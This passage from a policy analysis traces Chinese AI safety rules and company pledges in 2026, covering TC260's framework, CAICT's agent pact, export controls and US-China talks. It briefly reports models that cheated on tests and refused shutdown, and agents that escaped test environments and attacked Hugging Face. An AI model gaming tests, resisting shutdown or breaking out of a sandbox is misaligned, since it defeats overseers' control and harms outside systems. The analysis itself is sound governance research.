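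The larger difference is legal. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York has passed a similar act. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act. In these places, legislators took up practices that companies had first adopted voluntarily, without a party directive. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to do the same and make frontier safety policies compulsory.

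### New rules and pledges since July 2026

State agencies responded to Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 the same day, at least in words. The National Development and Reform Commission and its partners issued their plan for international cooperation, which, according to a China Media Group notice (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*, aims to carry out Xi's instruction that AI should be a public good for all humanity. The next day CnAISDA held a closed workshop for more than 70 people on testing frontier models and on getting countries to recognise each other's standards. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University, 2026) reports that a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is. CnAISDA announced no new company commitments.

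Other measures were under way before Xi spoke. In May the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission had issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. It requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour, and it leaves final decisions to the user. Officials also began drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Four days before the speech, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported that the authorities had started building a benchmark to test large models for problems such as data leaks and invented answers. If a signal from Xi prompted the May policy, it was more likely his January warning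 to the Politburo about losing control of future technologies.

TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September, 59 days after Xi's speech in Shanghai. The framework's guiding principle, to raise awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable, closely matches one of the speech's four main points. The speech had less influence on the release date, because TC260 has released a version every September and launched this one at the opening of the annual National Cybersecurity Publicity Week.

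The new version has a separate appendix on agents. OhmyNews compares its advice to how a company manages staff. An agent should have a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve its riskier actions, and its operator should revoke its credentials when retiring it. The drafters also added five grades of risk and rules for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under supervision. They discuss models that cheated on tests and refused to shut down. They also list foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a risk inherent in AI, though American developers would probably not consider this a safety issue.

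A day later, a foreign ministry spokesman who was asked about warnings from American researchers cited the framework and told reporters that China takes the "inherent and secondary" risks of AI seriously, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). On 1 September, a senior CAC official had warned about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July when they attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The same month, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American models as a threat to China's infrastructure.

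Chen's essay also shows how a party goal survives while its meaning changes. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), he called for an AI safety supervision platform (人工智能安全监管平台), a term that differs by one word from the supervision system in the plenum decision. But his list of six risks begins with threats to political security, starting with deepfakes and rumours spread by hostile forces, and does not include loss of control.

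Foreign policy moved faster. Chinese and American officials discussed AI around trade talks in September (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, to meet in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other (Xinhua, *前沿模型能力加速跃升 AI治理迎来新考验*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent wanted the talks to share good practice in testing advanced models. When Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should make sure AI stays under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026), the same words he had used in his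 2023 initiative. An exchange on testing may matter more to companies than Xi's statement, since somebody in China will need access to their models to have any practices to share.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission told reporters that the government was speeding up AI legislation to cover the whole life of a system, from data and computing power to use. He said developers and operators must manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He also promised them a transition period and sandboxes, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. As summarized in SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, Bloomberg interpreted the plans as an attempt to strike a balance amid fears that AI could run out of control or help cyberattackers.

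The next day, CAICT launched a self-discipline pact on AI agents with Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group, Alibaba, Douyin and others at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, with the backing of 20 organisations, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). The safety measure, one of eight, commits members to assess risks, monitor agents as they run, control their behaviour and cut them off when something goes wrong. It is meant to guard against agents that exceed their authority, leak private data or behave uncontrollably (行为失控). Under the pact, users keep the final say over important matters.

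The concern about uncontrollable agents, which CAICT had dropped from the company commitments in July 2025, therefore returned in a stronger form. The cut-off comes closer than any other CAICT pledge to a promise to stop, but it applies to a running agent. The companies have still made no promise about halting the development of a dangerous model.

Xi had used the phrase "loss of control" 110 days before the pact, so the pact could be the company response that the party-signal view predicts. But it was released at a conference, and Lianhe Zaobao's account does not connect it with Xi. The May policy is the more obvious source. In it, three agencies told developers to intervene in, block and recover from bad behaviour by agents, and six months later CAICT's signatories promised to do much of this.

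People from some of the same companies contributed to a report with more demanding recommendations. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Zeng Yi led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, recommends dangerous-capability tests before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance and the option of shutting a system down. It also recommends that outsiders be able to check whether companies keep their safety commitments. The contributors include people from CAICT, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, but a disclaimer says the text represents no institution's position, so contributing did not commit any of them to the recommendations.

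### Open models and export controls

Xi's support for open-source AI was one of the clearest messages in his Shanghai speech, but a later measure is in tension with it. Reuters and the *Financial Times* had reported in July that the authorities were considering restricting foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. Laboratory leaders told Graylin they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing their models. Graylin suggested that officials might disagree among themselves, might not yet have told the companies, or might be considering something narrower.

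On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to China's list of controlled technology exports, many of them in AI. Exporters would need a licence for 26 and could not export the other 14. The public had a month to comment, but an interim rule immediately required companies to register before exporting any of these technologies. In *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim register and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Registration applies to selling a technology abroad, licensing it to foreigners or handing control of it to a foreign owner. It is less clear what counts as exporting an AI model than what counts as exporting metal, which matters a great deal to companies that give their models away online.

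The catalogue has lately listed technologies that other countries depend on, such as rare-earth processing, which suggests that the motive is economic leverage at least as much as safety. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Shanghai collection, had expected regulators to forbid clear misuse without imposing a blanket ban on open models, and it is unclear from the draft whether she was right. Wang Ruomeng said on 3 November that the government would keep encouraging open development until 2030. Xi had clearly endorsed openness, yet officials drafted controls that might limit it, which suggests that they feel free to balance one of his messages against another.

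### Regulation first, or pledges first

The record since 2024 supports two accounts of how directives and pledges are connected. Directives may work mainly through regulators, with pledges as a by-product of the same effort. Or the state may use pledges to find out what companies will accept before it writes rules. The best evidence for the second account is the precedent Singer cites from 2019 and 2020, when AIIA's recommendations and pledge came before binding rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

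There is little evidence that the 2024 commitments shaped later rules. The most likely sign of their influence is Wang Ruomeng's call for disclosure, since the signatories had promised to publish their safety measures and explain the risks of their models. But he was asking companies to disclose incidents and vulnerabilities, which the pledge does not require, and TC260 had recommended disclosure three months before the companies signed. Pre-release testing isn't evidence of influence either, because the CAC had already made security assessments compulsory in 2023. The promise to take care when releasing open models has no counterpart yet in a later rule, unless the commerce ministry's register counts as one.

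Agents are the best-documented case, and there the rules mostly came before the companies' commitments, rather than the commitments serving as a trial run for the rules. In December 2024 companies promised only to study the control of agents, and CAICT removed that example in 2025. Three agencies set requirements in May 2026, and the companies' pact followed in November. Companies can also influence the rules more directly than by signing pledges, since TC260 organised 26 research institutes, universities and companies to write the third version of its framework.

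The regulatory account fits most of the rest. According to The Standard, China's system relies on obligations for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. None of these requires a pledge from a company. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that MIIT had counted nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, whereas companies have made only a handful of pledges. State agencies also cite leaders' statements as their reason for acting, as in the cooperation plan, while neither of CAICT's two safety commitments mentions such a statement. However, regulators, like CAICT, had often begun the work before the directive. The leaders most visibly changed the vocabulary, and some of that had come from the regulators.

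Attention has also not gone mainly to the risks described in the pledges' frontier clauses. On 2 December 2026 MIIT, the ministry behind the company commitments, asked for comments on a plan for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that robots would have to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on and must not encourage people to become emotionally dependent on them. The ministry is therefore willing to write strict rules, and it began with a product that Chinese factories are about to ship in large numbers.

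The mandatory standard for agent safety will be a better test of whether pledges help shape later rules. If its drafters adopt the cut-off from the November pact and set conditions for its use that companies have already tried, the pact will have served as a trial for regulation after all. If they rely instead on the May policy and TC260's appendix, CAICT will have collected signatures for requirements that other agencies had already written.
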